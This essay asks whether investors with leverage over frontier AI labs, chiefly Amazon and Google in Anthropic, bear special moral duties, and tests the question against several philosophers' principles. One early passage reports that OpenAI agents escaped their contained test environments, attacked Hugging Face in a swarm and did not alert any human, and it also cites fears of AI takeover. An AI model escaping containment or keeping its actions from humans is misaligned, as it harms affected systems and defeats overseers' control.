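# Does the Power to Restrain an AI Lab Give Its Investors Special Duties?

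## The question and the investors it concerns

Companies that build the most capable AI models rely largely on investors' money, and those investors differ widely in what they can do about the companies' conduct. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all of it in non-voting stock. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee, and sell rival models. Someone who bought a single ordinary share that morning has a vote but no other hold on Anthropic, and the founders keep a bare majority of the votes on general matters.

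Suppose that Anthropic, or another company like it, were about to do something reckless. Amazon or Google might be able to slow it down, but a small shareholder could not. This difference may seem to give Amazon and Google a special moral duty to step in, meaning one that the small shareholder does not have, whatever the law may require of shareholders. Whether they have this duty depends partly on ethics and partly on how far they could actually slow the company down.

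### Frontier labs and their money

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. "General-purpose" means one model can help with many kinds of work; Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, mention software design, legal work and scientific discovery. Anthropic is the first frontier lab to sell shares to the public. OpenAI does not plan to do so before 2027.

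The labs need outside capital mainly because computing is expensive and they have to commit to buying it years ahead. Each new Claude model has to be bigger than the last, with more data and computing power. According to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic has promised since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its sales. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total higher, at roughly $800 billion, and a columnist in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts it at about $900 billion. Cancellable and planned contracts, which AFP leaves out of its minimum, probably account for most of the difference.

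Past losses explain much less of the need for money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. That reserve backs Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing it has not yet used. By the Business Times columnist's figures, the reserve and the proceeds of the listing together would cover only about a quarter of those commitments.

Much of this capital comes from other technology companies. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic placed $26 billion of stock privately with a group that included Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Other backers are purely financial. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists the investment firms ICONIQ Capital, Coatue Management and Sequoia Capital and the Singaporean state investor GIC, with stakes worth billions of dollars each. The sizes of these stakes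 come from press reports, since Anthropic's prospectus does not name most investors who hold under 5%. The public listing adds ordinary shareholders, some of whom will not have chosen the company. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz expect the stock to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly, and then anyone who saves through a fund that tracks the index will own a small part of Anthropic.

### The vocabulary, in a village pub

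Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse. The case of a drunk customer who plans to drive home from a village pub illustrates each one.

A *strategic backer* is an investor that also has a business tie to the lab, such as supplying its computing power or selling its models. A brewery that owns part of a pub and also supplies its beer is a strategic backer of the pub. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a public sale of shares, Anthropic similarly describes the holders of its non-voting stock as primarily "strategic business partners". A *passive funder* is an investor whose holding gives it no practical means of shaping the lab's decisions. A retired teacher who put a little money into the pub and gets a small payment each year is one. So is someone who buys a single Anthropic share, even though the share carries a vote.

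An investor may be both a "strategic backer" and a "passive funder", or neither, because the first label describes a business tie and the second a lack of power. A large investment fund with a seat on a lab's board is neither, since it sells the lab nothing but has some power over it. A brewery that invests in a pub is both if the pub could quickly replace its beer, since it then has a business tie but no power. Whether Amazon and Google are in the brewery's position is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

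A *control right* is a legal power over a company's decisions, such as a vote, a board seat or a veto. If the partnership agreement says the pub cannot stay open past eleven without the brewery's signature, the brewery has a control right. A lender who owns no part of a company can still negotiate a veto, as the Business Times columnist points out.

*Leverage* is the ability to change another party's conduct through one's relationship with it. The brewery has leverage if it can get the publican to stop serving people who are about to drive by threatening to cut off supply. The party with leverage is often not the one with control rights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from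 investors. The board had the control right, but the employees and investors had enough leverage to get its decision reversed. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, but the episode is still a reminder that investors can use leverage to undo a check on a lab as well as to impose one.

*Capacity* is the ability to make a harm less likely or less severe, at some sacrifice to oneself. A customer who sees the drunk man feeling for his car keys can take them from him, though this will start a quarrel. That customer has capacity but no leverage over the pub. *Contribution* means having helped to cause a harm or a risk, for instance by paying for it. The friend who bought the man his last three whiskies contributed to whatever happens on the road, even if the friend went home an hour ago and can no longer do anything about it.

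Responsibility comes in two kinds. *Backward-looking responsibility* is blame or liability for what one has already done or failed to do, such as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to act on a problem from now on, whether or not one is to blame for it. Villagers who jointly pay for a late bus to prevent drunk driving take on this kind of responsibility, even though they didn't cause the problem. The philosopher Iris Marion Young built an account of injustice around this idea. The duty to restrain a lab would also be forward-looking, although an investor who had that duty and ignored it might later deserve blame.

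### Why catastrophe is at issue

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped from the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (WYSO, 2026) reports that one agent led the attack and about 700 followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the attack as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In September he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

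Researchers dispute how large the danger is. NPR's reporters found that many of them, though not all, share some version of these fears. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Amodei is more hopeful, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Outsiders have doubted both his motives and his estimates. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes reactions to the September essay that range from calling it a "marketing ploy" ahead of the share sale to complaining that slowing down is far too little. None of these judgements is a measured probability. Any duty to prevent a harm presumably weakens as the harm becomes less likely, so someone who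 thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect the investors' duties to be lighter, if they have any.

### Two premises

The claim that strategic backers have special duties is the conclusion of a short argument:

- Moral premise: whoever has the capacity to prevent a serious harm has a duty to use it, and those without the capacity do not have that duty.
- Factual premise: strategic backers have the capacity to prevent serious harm from frontier AI, and passive funders do not.

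If both premises are true, strategic backers have a duty that passive funders lack. If the moral premise is false, Google may owe the public no more than the index-fund saver does, even if it has enormous power over Anthropic. If the factual premise is false, no investor has a duty under the moral premise, even if that premise is sound. The two premises also need different kinds of support. Showing that power creates obligations takes moral argument, while finding out whether Anthropic would delay a model because Google asked it to takes factual evidence.

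The conclusion is comparative, so passive funders may still have duties on other grounds, most obviously because every investor has helped pay for what the lab does. But some have contributed much more than others. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon and Google have together put in roughly $51 billion, and they also supply chips and customers. They have probably done more than any small shareholder to make Anthropic what it is. Someone who feels that they owe more may be responding to their power or to their larger part in creating the risk. Separating these two explanations requires other cases, in which two parties have contributed equally and only one can still act.

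The moral premise also has difficulty with power that an investor could have had but does not. If duties follow capacity, a backer can avoid them by buying stock without votes and asking no questions. Cautious investors then have a reason to avoid the very powers that would let them help. Defenders of the premise could reply that it also covers capacity an investor could reasonably acquire. That would close the loophole, but it would also give duties to considerably more people, perhaps including some passive funders who could organise themselves and have not tried.

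### Restraining a lab and preventing a harm

The factual premise is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that strategic backers can restrain the lab they have invested in. Suppose the brewery gets the pub to stop serving at nine o'clock. The roads are probably safer if the next pub is ten miles away, but if there is another across the street, most of the drinkers will go there. The brewery has the same leverage over its own pub in both cases, but it can do little to prevent a crash in the second.

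If one frontier AI lab holds back, others can continue. In his September essay, Amodei sorted his proposals by how many parties each one needs. A lab can admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access much like an employee's, on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Limits on the pace of progress need coordination among labs in democratic countries, and after that an understanding with authoritarian governments. In the November sequel, he wrote of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and called a pause infeasible. AFP cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Martin thinks that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown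 unlikely.

Some of this testimony comes from people with a stake in it. A lab's chief executive has a motive to believe that stopping alone would achieve little, because the belief excuses him from stopping. The labs' conduct is more mixed than their arguments. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing in October, concluded that apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Yet Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. On the same day OpenAI called for common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems do not lose ground to faster rivals. Labs will evidently accept some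 delay on their own, but they fear that a longer one would put them behind their rivals.

The replacement effect, meaning how much rivals undo the benefit of restraining one lab, probably depends on the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests. A backer that had persuaded OpenAI to isolate those agents properly would have prevented the attack, and no competitor would have carried it out instead. Persuading OpenAI to postpone a more powerful model would do much less to reduce the risk that somebody builds one carelessly, since another lab could build it a few months later. Demands for better safeguards therefore look more promising than demands for delay, at least where the danger comes from one lab's own systems.

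Restraint at one lab could also spread to others. Amodei argues that good practices at Anthropic push other companies to copy them, and he tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. His own hiring experience is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but if he is right, an investor that improves one lab also improves others.

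Investors can reduce the danger without restraining any lab, for instance by paying for defences against AI-run cyberattacks or supporting legislation. Google can also hold back its own Gemini models. None of that requires a stake in Anthropic, so it cannot give Google a special duty as Anthropic's investor. The factual premise is true only if a strategic backer can change what the lab does, through a control right or leverage, and the change leaves the world at less risk after the other labs have responded.

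## Philosophical principles that tie duties to the ability to help

Several philosophers defend versions of the claim that whoever can prevent a serious harm has a duty to do so, but they disagree about why. Peter Singer thinks the ability to help is enough. Robert Goodin bases the duty on how much the victim depends on the helper, and David Miller treats ability as one of several ties that can make a person responsible. Another version, written for shareholders, adds conditions about what the helper knows and who else might act. All of these views imply that a strong swimmer alone beside a drowning child must try to save the child. The views differ more about investors, who may have the power to help because they helped fund the danger.

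An imaginary case makes the principles easier to compare. Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that its own tests show could run large cyberattacks. Suppose also that Amazon could get Anthropic to fix the fault first by refusing to sell the model to its cloud customers, though Amazon would lose some fees and strain the partnership. In reality, Amazon may not have this power. A nurse who owns one Anthropic share reads about the danger in the news but can do nothing about the release.

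### The Kew Gardens principle

In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book about how universities should use the shares they own, John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann named a principle after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had seen or heard the attack and done nothing, though later researchers found that number exaggerated. The book grew out of a Yale seminar at a time when students were pressing universities over companies that polluted, made antipersonnel weapons or operated in South Africa.

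Under the Kew Gardens principle, people can have a duty to prevent a harm they did not cause. Four conditions decide whether they have it and how strong it is:

- Need: someone faces a serious harm, and the duty grows with the harm.
- Proximity: the person knows about the harm or ought to know. Physical nearness matters mainly because it brings knowledge.
- Capability: the person can do something that would help and that it is reasonable to expect of them.
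- Last resort: nobody else is likely to help. The duty is stronger when there are fewer other possible helpers.

The last condition is the easiest to abuse, since each neighbour in Kew Gardens could have assumed that another had already phoned the police.

Amazon meets the first three conditions in the imaginary case. The danger is serious, Amazon presumably hears more about the model than the public does because it is a supplier and reseller, and by assumption it can delay the release. Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether Google, a regulator or Anthropic's own staff would step in. The nurse knows about the danger but does not meet the capability condition, so she has no duty under the principle to stop the release.

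The nurse still has some duty, because the book also gives every shareholder a duty as a part-owner. Mundheim, in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, explains that Simon, Powers and Gunnemann start from a "moral minimum": a company must not earn its profits by causing "social injury", which is harm to consumers, employees or other people. Under this principle, a shareholder must take whatever action he can to prevent or correct such injury. If another shareholder proposed a resolution on safety testing, the nurse would have to vote for it. Amazon has the same duty but can do much more to fulfil it.

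Their definition of social injury fits strategic backers badly because it leaves out companies that only do business with a harmful company. Renting chips to Anthropic and reselling its models would therefore not count as causing injury, and Amazon's duty would come from its shares alone, even though most of its leverage probably comes from the business tie. The book's guidelines also forbid a university to buy stock to challenge a company's policy, so they create no duty to acquire power that one lacks. Investors who already own stock should generally keep it. A 1972 letter to The Harvard Crimson, *The Ethical Investor*, defended Harvard's decision to hold its shares in the oil company Gulf, on the grounds that a university should use a shareholder's powers to correct harmful policies and that selling removes the pressure.

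One of the book's hypothetical cases resembles the position of a frontier lab among its rivals. A company discharges industrial waste into rivers within the legal limits, and cleaning up would take massive spending that its competitors would not have to match. Mundheim reports that Simon, Powers and Gunnemann classify the discharge as a social injury but want shareholders to press the company to lead an industry-wide effort, since acting alone would put it at a disadvantage. On this reasoning, Amazon should perhaps push Anthropic to seek common standards for releasing models. Mundheim doubts that even an industry-wide effort would always work, because customers may switch to a substitute that pollutes in its own way. Because of this replacement effect across industries, fulfilling a duty to press for collective action may also achieve little.

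Business ethicists have made limited use of the principle. *Ethical Decision-making in Extreme Operating Environments* (Singal, Wokutch and colleagues, 2014) used it to examine how businesses responded to emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina and the 2012 conflict in Gaza. In an early review, *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, Peat (1973) objected that the murder was only a metaphor and that the book relied on it without examining how a shareholder's conduct causes harm. He also thought that trading shares on an exchange differs greatly from supplying venture capital or buying newly issued stock. This second objection helps the nurse more than Amazon, because if she bought her share on the exchange, her money went to the previous holder, whereas Amazon's investments paid for Anthropic's work directly.

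### Singer's principle

Singer drops most of these conditions. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) sets out the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Such a sacrifice could be causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. If I pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, I ought to wade in, because muddying my clothes is trivial compared with the child's death. Singer applied the principle to East Bengal, where by November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees.

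Singer also gives a moderate version, in which we must prevent something very bad unless we would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Losing a leg is morally significant but less bad than a child's death, so the strong version would require someone to give up a leg to save a child, and the moderate version would not. Singer thinks the strong version is correct and offers the moderate one only to show that even a cautious principle would change how rich people live.

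Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. Singer argues that a child ten yards away and a refugee ten thousand miles away have the same claim on our help, provided we can help both equally well. The fact that other people around the pond are doing nothing doesn't excuse me either. Amazon therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that Google had kept quiet about the dangerous model. It could cite what it would sacrifice by acting, including any promise to Anthropic it would break by refusing to sell the model, but a broken promise would hardly outweigh a large cyberattack.

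The nurse has no duty to delay the release, because she cannot. The principle still applies to what she can do, such as writing to her representative or giving to a group that strengthens hospitals against cyberattacks. Singer says he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving. So she and Amazon have the same basic duty, but it requires more of Amazon because Amazon can prevent more harm.

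Under Singer's principle, the duty does not depend on being an investor. An engineer who owned no stock but could delay the release by refusing to sign off on it would have the same duty as Amazon. The principle therefore supports the moral premise in its purest form, but it gives strategic backers no duty that other people with the same power lack.

Singer wrote about individuals, and companies might not have duties of rescue at all. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann confine the corporate duty to harms that a company itself causes. By contrast, Friedland (2015), in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, starts from the laws in several countries that require people to help others in distress. He argues on both utilitarian grounds (the best overall results) and contractualist grounds (rules that people could agree on) that large companies should also use their power to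 help. If he is right, Amazon has a duty even if its stake in Anthropic is irrelevant.

### Goodin's vulnerability principle

Goodin's 1985 book, *Protecting the Vulnerable*, begins with duties that most people already accept, such as those of parents to children and doctors to patients. A common explanation is that people take on these duties voluntarily, much as they make promises. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a post on a blog about global ethics, presents this as the main rival to Goodin's view, which is that parents have special duties because their children depend on them. Strangers can depend on us too, so Goodin concludes that the welfare services a state provides are morally on a par with what we do for family and friends.

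According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, another post on the same blog, his principle is that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to our choices or depend on them. Someone is more vulnerable to an agent the more they have at stake and the more control the agent has over what happens. When people are vulnerable to what several agents could do together, the principle also gives those agents a responsibility to organise themselves.

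In the imaginary case, people whose hospitals and banks a cyberattack could disable are vulnerable to Amazon's decision, so Amazon has a special responsibility to protect them. It has this responsibility even though it never promised to look after the public when it bought shares and sold computing. Nobody is vulnerable to the nurse's decision. She might still belong to a group with a duty to organise, but Anthropic's founders could outvote all the ordinary shareholders together on general matters, so the group would have to rely on publicity or on help from larger investors.

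People who never deal with Amazon are vulnerable to it in little more than the sense that it could protect them, so in their case Goodin's principle comes close to a capacity principle. The two still differ when many agents could help. Singer gives each of them a full duty until somebody acts. On Goodin's view, the public depends less on Amazon if Google is willing to delay the release and could do so just as easily, and more if only Amazon can delay it.

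### Miller's objections and his alternative

In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) asks who should put a bad situation right. He calls the special obligation to do so *remedial responsibility*, and those who bear it owe the victims more than everyone else does. One possible way to assign it is the *capacity principle*, which gives the responsibility to those best able to carry it out. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post on Miller's article, illustrates the principle's appeal with a child drowning at a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility to save them.

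Miller's first criticism is that the capacity principle mixes two factors, how effective a person's help would be and how much that person would lose by helping. Suppose a boy falls out of a boat on a lake. Vera is the best swimmer on the shore, but the swim would permanently damage her injured shoulder. Tom is almost as likely to save the boy and would only get wet. Vera is more able in one sense and Tom in the other, and the principle does not settle which should go. Amazon and Google could easily be in the same position, if one had more influence over Anthropic and the other had less to lose.

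Defenders of the capacity principle can reply by stating how to weigh a person's ability to help against the burden of helping. Let H be the badness of the harm, p the amount by which a person's action lowers its probability, and c the burden on that person. One natural rule gives the duty to whoever has the highest value of pH − c. If Vera would lower the boy's risk of death by 95 percentage points and Tom by 94, Vera should go only if the extra percentage point of safety outweighs the damage to her shoulder. With this rule, defenders can answer Miller's complaint that the principle is unclear, but they need a common measure for deaths and damaged shoulders.

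Applied to investors, the rule could also favour giving the duty to the one with the most suspect motive. Google sells models that compete with Claude, so a delay at Anthropic might cost it nothing or even earn it money. Mundheim worried more generally about shareholders who press moral causes, since they are usually a minority of the owners. He considered whether business people should make only business judgements and leave social ones to politics, but he thought the strongest objection was that government regulation is too rigid to deal with every problem.

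Miller's second criticism is that the capacity principle assigns responsibility to those who can help now, regardless of how they came to be able to help and how others came to need it. Suppose that Olive, who cannot swim, rented out the boat knowing that its hull was rotten. Tom, who has done nothing wrong, gets the responsibility because he learned to swim, while Olive gets none. Similarly, if two investors had equal power over a lab and one traded its board seat for cheaper shares, the principle would burden only the one that kept its seat. It also treats people who knowingly took a risk the same as people whom others put at risk.

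There are at least two replies. One is to decide who should carry out the rescue separately from who should pay for it. Tom should swim, since Olive would drown, and Olive should compensate him afterwards. This works quite well for preventing an AI catastrophe, since nobody could be compensated after a failure. It also spreads financial losses more widely than one might expect, because if a delay lowers Anthropic's share price, the nurse loses money too, in proportion to her holding. The other reply is to treat people who gave up power to avoid responsibility as if they still had it. An investor that sold its board seat for that reason would still be answerable for not using it, although it could no longer act.

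Miller prefers to combine several principles. He holds that a person can be connected to a victim by having caused the harm, being morally to blame for it, being able to put it right, or belonging to the same community. He thinks any one of these connections can be enough for remedial responsibility when no other is present, because it matters more that somebody helps than that the burden is perfectly fair. When several people have connections to the victim, the strength of each connection has to be weighed. Miller offers no formula for this and relies on considered judgement about particular cases.

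Amazon is connected to potential victims by its power and by its large part in financing Anthropic. The nurse has only a tiny causal connection, and even that is uncertain, for the reason Peat gave about shares bought on an exchange. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, considers people who believe that contributing to a harm makes them responsible but do not know whether, or how much, they have contributed. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities. On Miller's account, Amazon has the greater responsibility either way, but anyone who shares Jubb's doubts will have to base more of that responsibility on Amazon's power.

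### One rescue under all the principles

The boy in the lake separates the principles more sharply. Vera, Tom and Olive all see him fall, and nobody else is near.

| Principle | Who should swim | What Olive owes |
|---|---|---|
| Kew Gardens | Tom, and perhaps Vera if Tom refuses | To call for help, as any bystander should |
| Singer's, strong version | Tom, and Vera if Tom refuses | To call for help, as any bystander should |
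| Singer's, moderate version | Tom; Vera may stay ashore even if Tom refuses | To call for help, as any bystander should |
| Vulnerability | Vera slightly more than Tom | To help the others arrange a rescue |
| Capacity, judged by effectiveness | Vera | Little, since she can do little |
| Capacity, judged by cost | Tom | Little, since she can do little |
| Miller's combined account | Tom | More than anyone, including the costs of the rescue |

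If Tom refuses to go in, the strong version of Singer's principle requires Vera to go in, since a damaged shoulder is much less bad than a death. The moderate version lets her stay out, because damage to her shoulder is surely morally significant. Most people would probably hope that she went in but hesitate to condemn her if she did not. The equivalent for an investor is a serious loss that it would have to accept only because another investor had refused a smaller one.

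Olive's case divides the three accounts in another way. Her fault makes no difference under Singer's principle, and the Kew Gardens principle covers people who did not cause the harm. Only Miller's account gives her more responsibility than the other people there because of what she did. The moral minimum that accompanies the Kew Gardens principle would lead to a similar result, since it requires those who cause an injury to correct it. Suppose that Olive can swim, though less well than Tom. Singer would still send Tom. On Miller's account, Olive should arguably go first, unless her weaker swimming put the boy at much greater risk.

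Amazon has Vera's ability to help and, like Olive, played some part in creating the danger. The nurse is more like somebody who once paid Olive a few pence towards the boat. An account of Amazon's duties should include both its contribution to the danger and its ability to help, which is the reason for turning to it in an emergency.

### Three roles for the ability to help

Ability can be the *source* of a duty, as it is for Singer. On this view, anyone with leverage over the lab has a duty to restrain it, whether or not they invested. An investor without leverage has no such duty, though it may have others if it can prevent harm in other ways.

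Ability can instead be a *condition*. The duty then comes from something else, such as owning part of the company or having helped to create the risk, and it applies only to those who can act on it. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so an investor with no leverage has no duty to restrain the lab. But the reason for the duty remains, and the duty will apply as soon as the investor gains some influence. An investor with such a reason should arguably avoid making itself powerless, much as a babysitter should not get drunk and then claim to be unable to look after the child. The babysitter's duty comes from having agreed to the job, and being sober is only needed to carry it out.

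Finally, ability can set the *scale* of a duty that everyone with the same connection has. In *The Ethical Investor*, for example, every shareholder must do what he can, and Young similarly uses power to help decide what people who already share a responsibility should do. On this view, the nurse owes something small, such as a vote or a signature on a letter, and owes nothing further only when there is nothing she can do. Peat objected that this could require people to act "no matter how futile the effort may appear". A defender could set a minimum chance of helping, below which nobody need act.

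The moral premise is that ability is enough for a duty and that there is no duty without it. All three roles are compatible with the second claim, at least where ability is completely absent, but only the first role supports the claim that ability is enough. If ability is merely a condition or a scale, Amazon can still have a duty that the nurse lacks, but the duty comes from its stake in Anthropic or its contribution to the risk. In that case, if neither of these gave investors a duty, Amazon would have none, however much power it had.

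### How much the principles demand

If duties depend on ability, the most able people may have very demanding duties. Singer accepts this. On the strong version of his principle, a person should keep giving to famine relief until giving more would cause as much suffering to himself and his dependants as it would relieve. He answers the complaint that hardly anyone lives like this by saying that the fault lies with ordinary standards. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson argued that people who hear demands far beyond their capacities will stop obeying the moral code altogether. Singer replies that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. The argument also concerns only what we should require of other people, not what we ourselves ought to do.

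Catastrophic risks make the demands larger still. If a disaster would kill a million people, and pressure from Amazon would lower its probability by one in ten thousand, that pressure would save a hundred lives on average. Almost any commercial loss would look small in comparison. If rival labs would soon release equally dangerous models, the reduction might be only one in a million, which would save one life on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the size of the duty depends on uncertain estimates of the risk and the replacement effect. Singer similarly thinks we need not give aid where it is unlikely to be effective.

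Defenders of less demanding principles reply by limiting the sacrifice required. The Kew Gardens principle requires only what is reasonable, and the guidelines in *The Ethical Investor* excuse a university from action that would impair its educational work. A similar limit might excuse Amazon from losses that threatened its whole business, but not from losing a few months of fees. The limit has to be specific, however. In a later postscript, Singer concedes that his own moderate version is too weak because it makes the duty too easy to avoid. People can decide for themselves what is morally significant, and an executive could sincerely include market share.

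The objection is also weaker for companies than for people. A duty to relieve all suffering would leave a person no room for family, friendship or work they care about. Amazon has no private life, though its shareholders and employees do, and they would bear the losses. Peat notes that in the 1970s the law tightly restricted banks and mutual funds from sacrificing the returns of the people whose money they held, while foundations with broad charitable purposes could put social causes ahead of returns. An investor that manages other people's savings may thus have great influence over a company but little right to use it at the savers' expense.

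A different reply appeals to fair shares. Singer discusses the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund, because if everyone in his circumstances gave that much, there would be enough for the refugees. He answers that this draws an actual conclusion from a hypothetical premise. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would take an estimated £464 million, and only about £65 million had come in, so anyone who stopped at £5 would leave people to die because others had not given. If others do give, the duty shrinks because less remains to be done. The philosopher Liam Murphy later defended the opposing view, that a person's duty to help does not grow when other people fail to do their part. A fair-shares view would let Vera stay ashore if she and Tom had agreed to take turns and it was his turn, which seems hard to accept while the boy is drowning.

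Fair shares are also harder to define for influence than for money. Five pounds buys some food whatever other people give, but half of the pressure needed to delay a model may achieve nothing. If Anthropic would give way only to Amazon and Google together, neither could do its share alone. Each would first have to ask whether the other was willing, and under Goodin's principle for groups, asking is part of their duty. If Amazon could secure the delay alone, Google's refusal would not weaken Amazon's pressure, and Amazon could complain only that Google had left it to bear the whole burden.

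## Young's four parameters applied to AI investors

Singer, Goodin and the Kew Gardens principle all begin with someone who could help a victim. Iris Marion Young, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, began with people doing ordinary things, such as buying shirts, and asked what they owe to the people who sew the shirts. She argued that shoppers share a responsibility because they take part in the clothing trade, and that their power matters mainly for deciding what they should do about it. If she is right, Amazon's duty towards people whom Anthropic's models might harm comes from its participation rather than its power, and somebody saving for a pension has a responsibility as well.

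Young set out this *social connection model* in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), a shorter version of which appeared under the same title in 2005. She died in August 2006, and her book *Responsibility for Justice* was published in 2011. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the book is unfinished and may have been edited more than its preface indicates, since it mentions the financial collapse of 2008.

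### Sweatshops and structural injustice

Young's main example is the sweatshop. The workers are mostly women and girls, some 13 or 14 years old. They may sew for 10 to 16 hours a day in the busy season and often earn far less than the legal minimum wage. Those who try to form a union risk dismissal, beatings or worse.

Young traces one supply chain between shoppers at the American department store J.C. Penney and the workers who sew their clothes. The store bought clothes from a US importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, which divided the work among many small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Across the industry, wages often come to less than 6% of the retail price.

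Some people in this chain deserve blame, including managers who hire thugs to beat workers and officials who profit from ignoring the law. But their wrongdoing does not explain why sweatshops are so common. A factory owner can say, often truthfully, that rivals would undercut him if he paid more, and the government of a poor country can say that it has to compete for investment. Young calls the result *structural injustice*. It exists when many people's actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop their abilities, while giving other people power or plenty. Most participants pursue ordinary goals within accepted rules.

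Another example, from the book, is a single mother called Sandy, who has to leave her flat because the landlord has sold the building to a developer. She cannot find an affordable flat within reach of her job. She meets some discrimination, but almost no one wrongs her, and her main problem is the combined effect of many ordinary decisions about housing and jobs.

### Liability and social connection

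Courts, and most people in everyday life, use what Young calls the *liability model*. Holding someone responsible under it normally requires showing that they caused the harm, acted voluntarily, and knew enough about the situation. Young wants to keep this model, but she thinks it is not enough on its own for harms that come from thousands of people's combined conduct, because nobody can trace which purchase led to which blocked fire exit. Her own model differs from it in five ways.

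| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those at fault; finding them clears everyone else | Everyone who takes part, even after a court has convicted the worst offenders |
| Normal practice | An acceptable baseline, from which the wrong departs | Possibly unjust itself |
| Time | Mainly the past: punishment or compensation | Mainly the future: changing a process that still does harm |
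| Division | Each culprit answers for a particular act | Participants share the responsibility, since nobody can separate out one person's part |
| Fulfilment | A culprit can pay or accept punishment alone | Participants have to join others in collective action |

Young's emphasis on the future explains why anti-sweatshop campaigners rarely demand that a bad factory close. For each one that shuts, she writes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. This is the replacement effect in another industry, and she proposes changing the conditions under which all factories compete. An investor who accepted her reasoning would care less about delaying one Claude model than about the rules and habits that govern every frontier lab.

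Young also had a practical reason for setting blame aside. Executives and shoppers who feel accused usually look for someone else to blame. In a structural injustice they can always find someone, because other people are responsible too. Young hoped that people would help more readily if nobody was blaming them.

### Connection comes before power

In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald distinguish three features of a special responsibility. Its *ground* is the reason a particular person has it, its *stringency* is how hard it is to justify ignoring it, and its *demandingness* is how much it requires. For Young, the ground is connection. She rejects the view, which she attributes to Singer, that everyone owes the same to everyone else. "It is not enough to say that the others are human", she writes, because obligations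 of justice arise from the institutions and practices that link people.

At a talk reported by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Young offered four parameters to help people work out "where to put one's energies" when they cannot fight every injustice: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Gordon (2007), in *Iris Marion Young on Political Responsibility*, quotes a 2004 article with a different list, made up of connection, power and privilege. The 2011 book leaves connection off the list, which makes its separate role clearer. Connection determines who shares the responsibility, and power and the other parameters then help each of those people decide what to do.

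On Young's account, it is wrong to say that all those with the capacity to prevent a serious harm, and only they, have a duty to do so. A powerful outsider with no connection to the injustice does not have this kind of responsibility, and a participant with hardly any power still does. But Young agrees that power matters. She calls it an important factor in distinguishing degrees of responsibility, though the responsibility itself comes from a connection to the injustice.

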